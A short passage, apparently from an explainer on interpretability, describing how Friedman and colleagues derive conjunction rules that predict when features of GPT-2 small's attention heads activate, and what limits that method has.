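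To extract the promoting rules for a feature, their program uses the head's weights to find pairs of inputs that should activate the feature, such as "If" followed later by "then". It ranks up to 10,000 pairs and keeps the best. The resulting description is a list of conjunctions that predicts the feature is active whenever the text contains at least one of the chosen pairs, and inactive otherwise.

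About 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, and some needed only one. The descriptions were less accurate in later layers, which combine information from longer patterns. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared passages where a feature was most active with passages where it was inactive, and left out those in between.

This method doesn't lower the model's performance, but the rules are only an approximation, and there are many of them. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each head. At 100 rules per feature, that is 10,000 rules per head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads.
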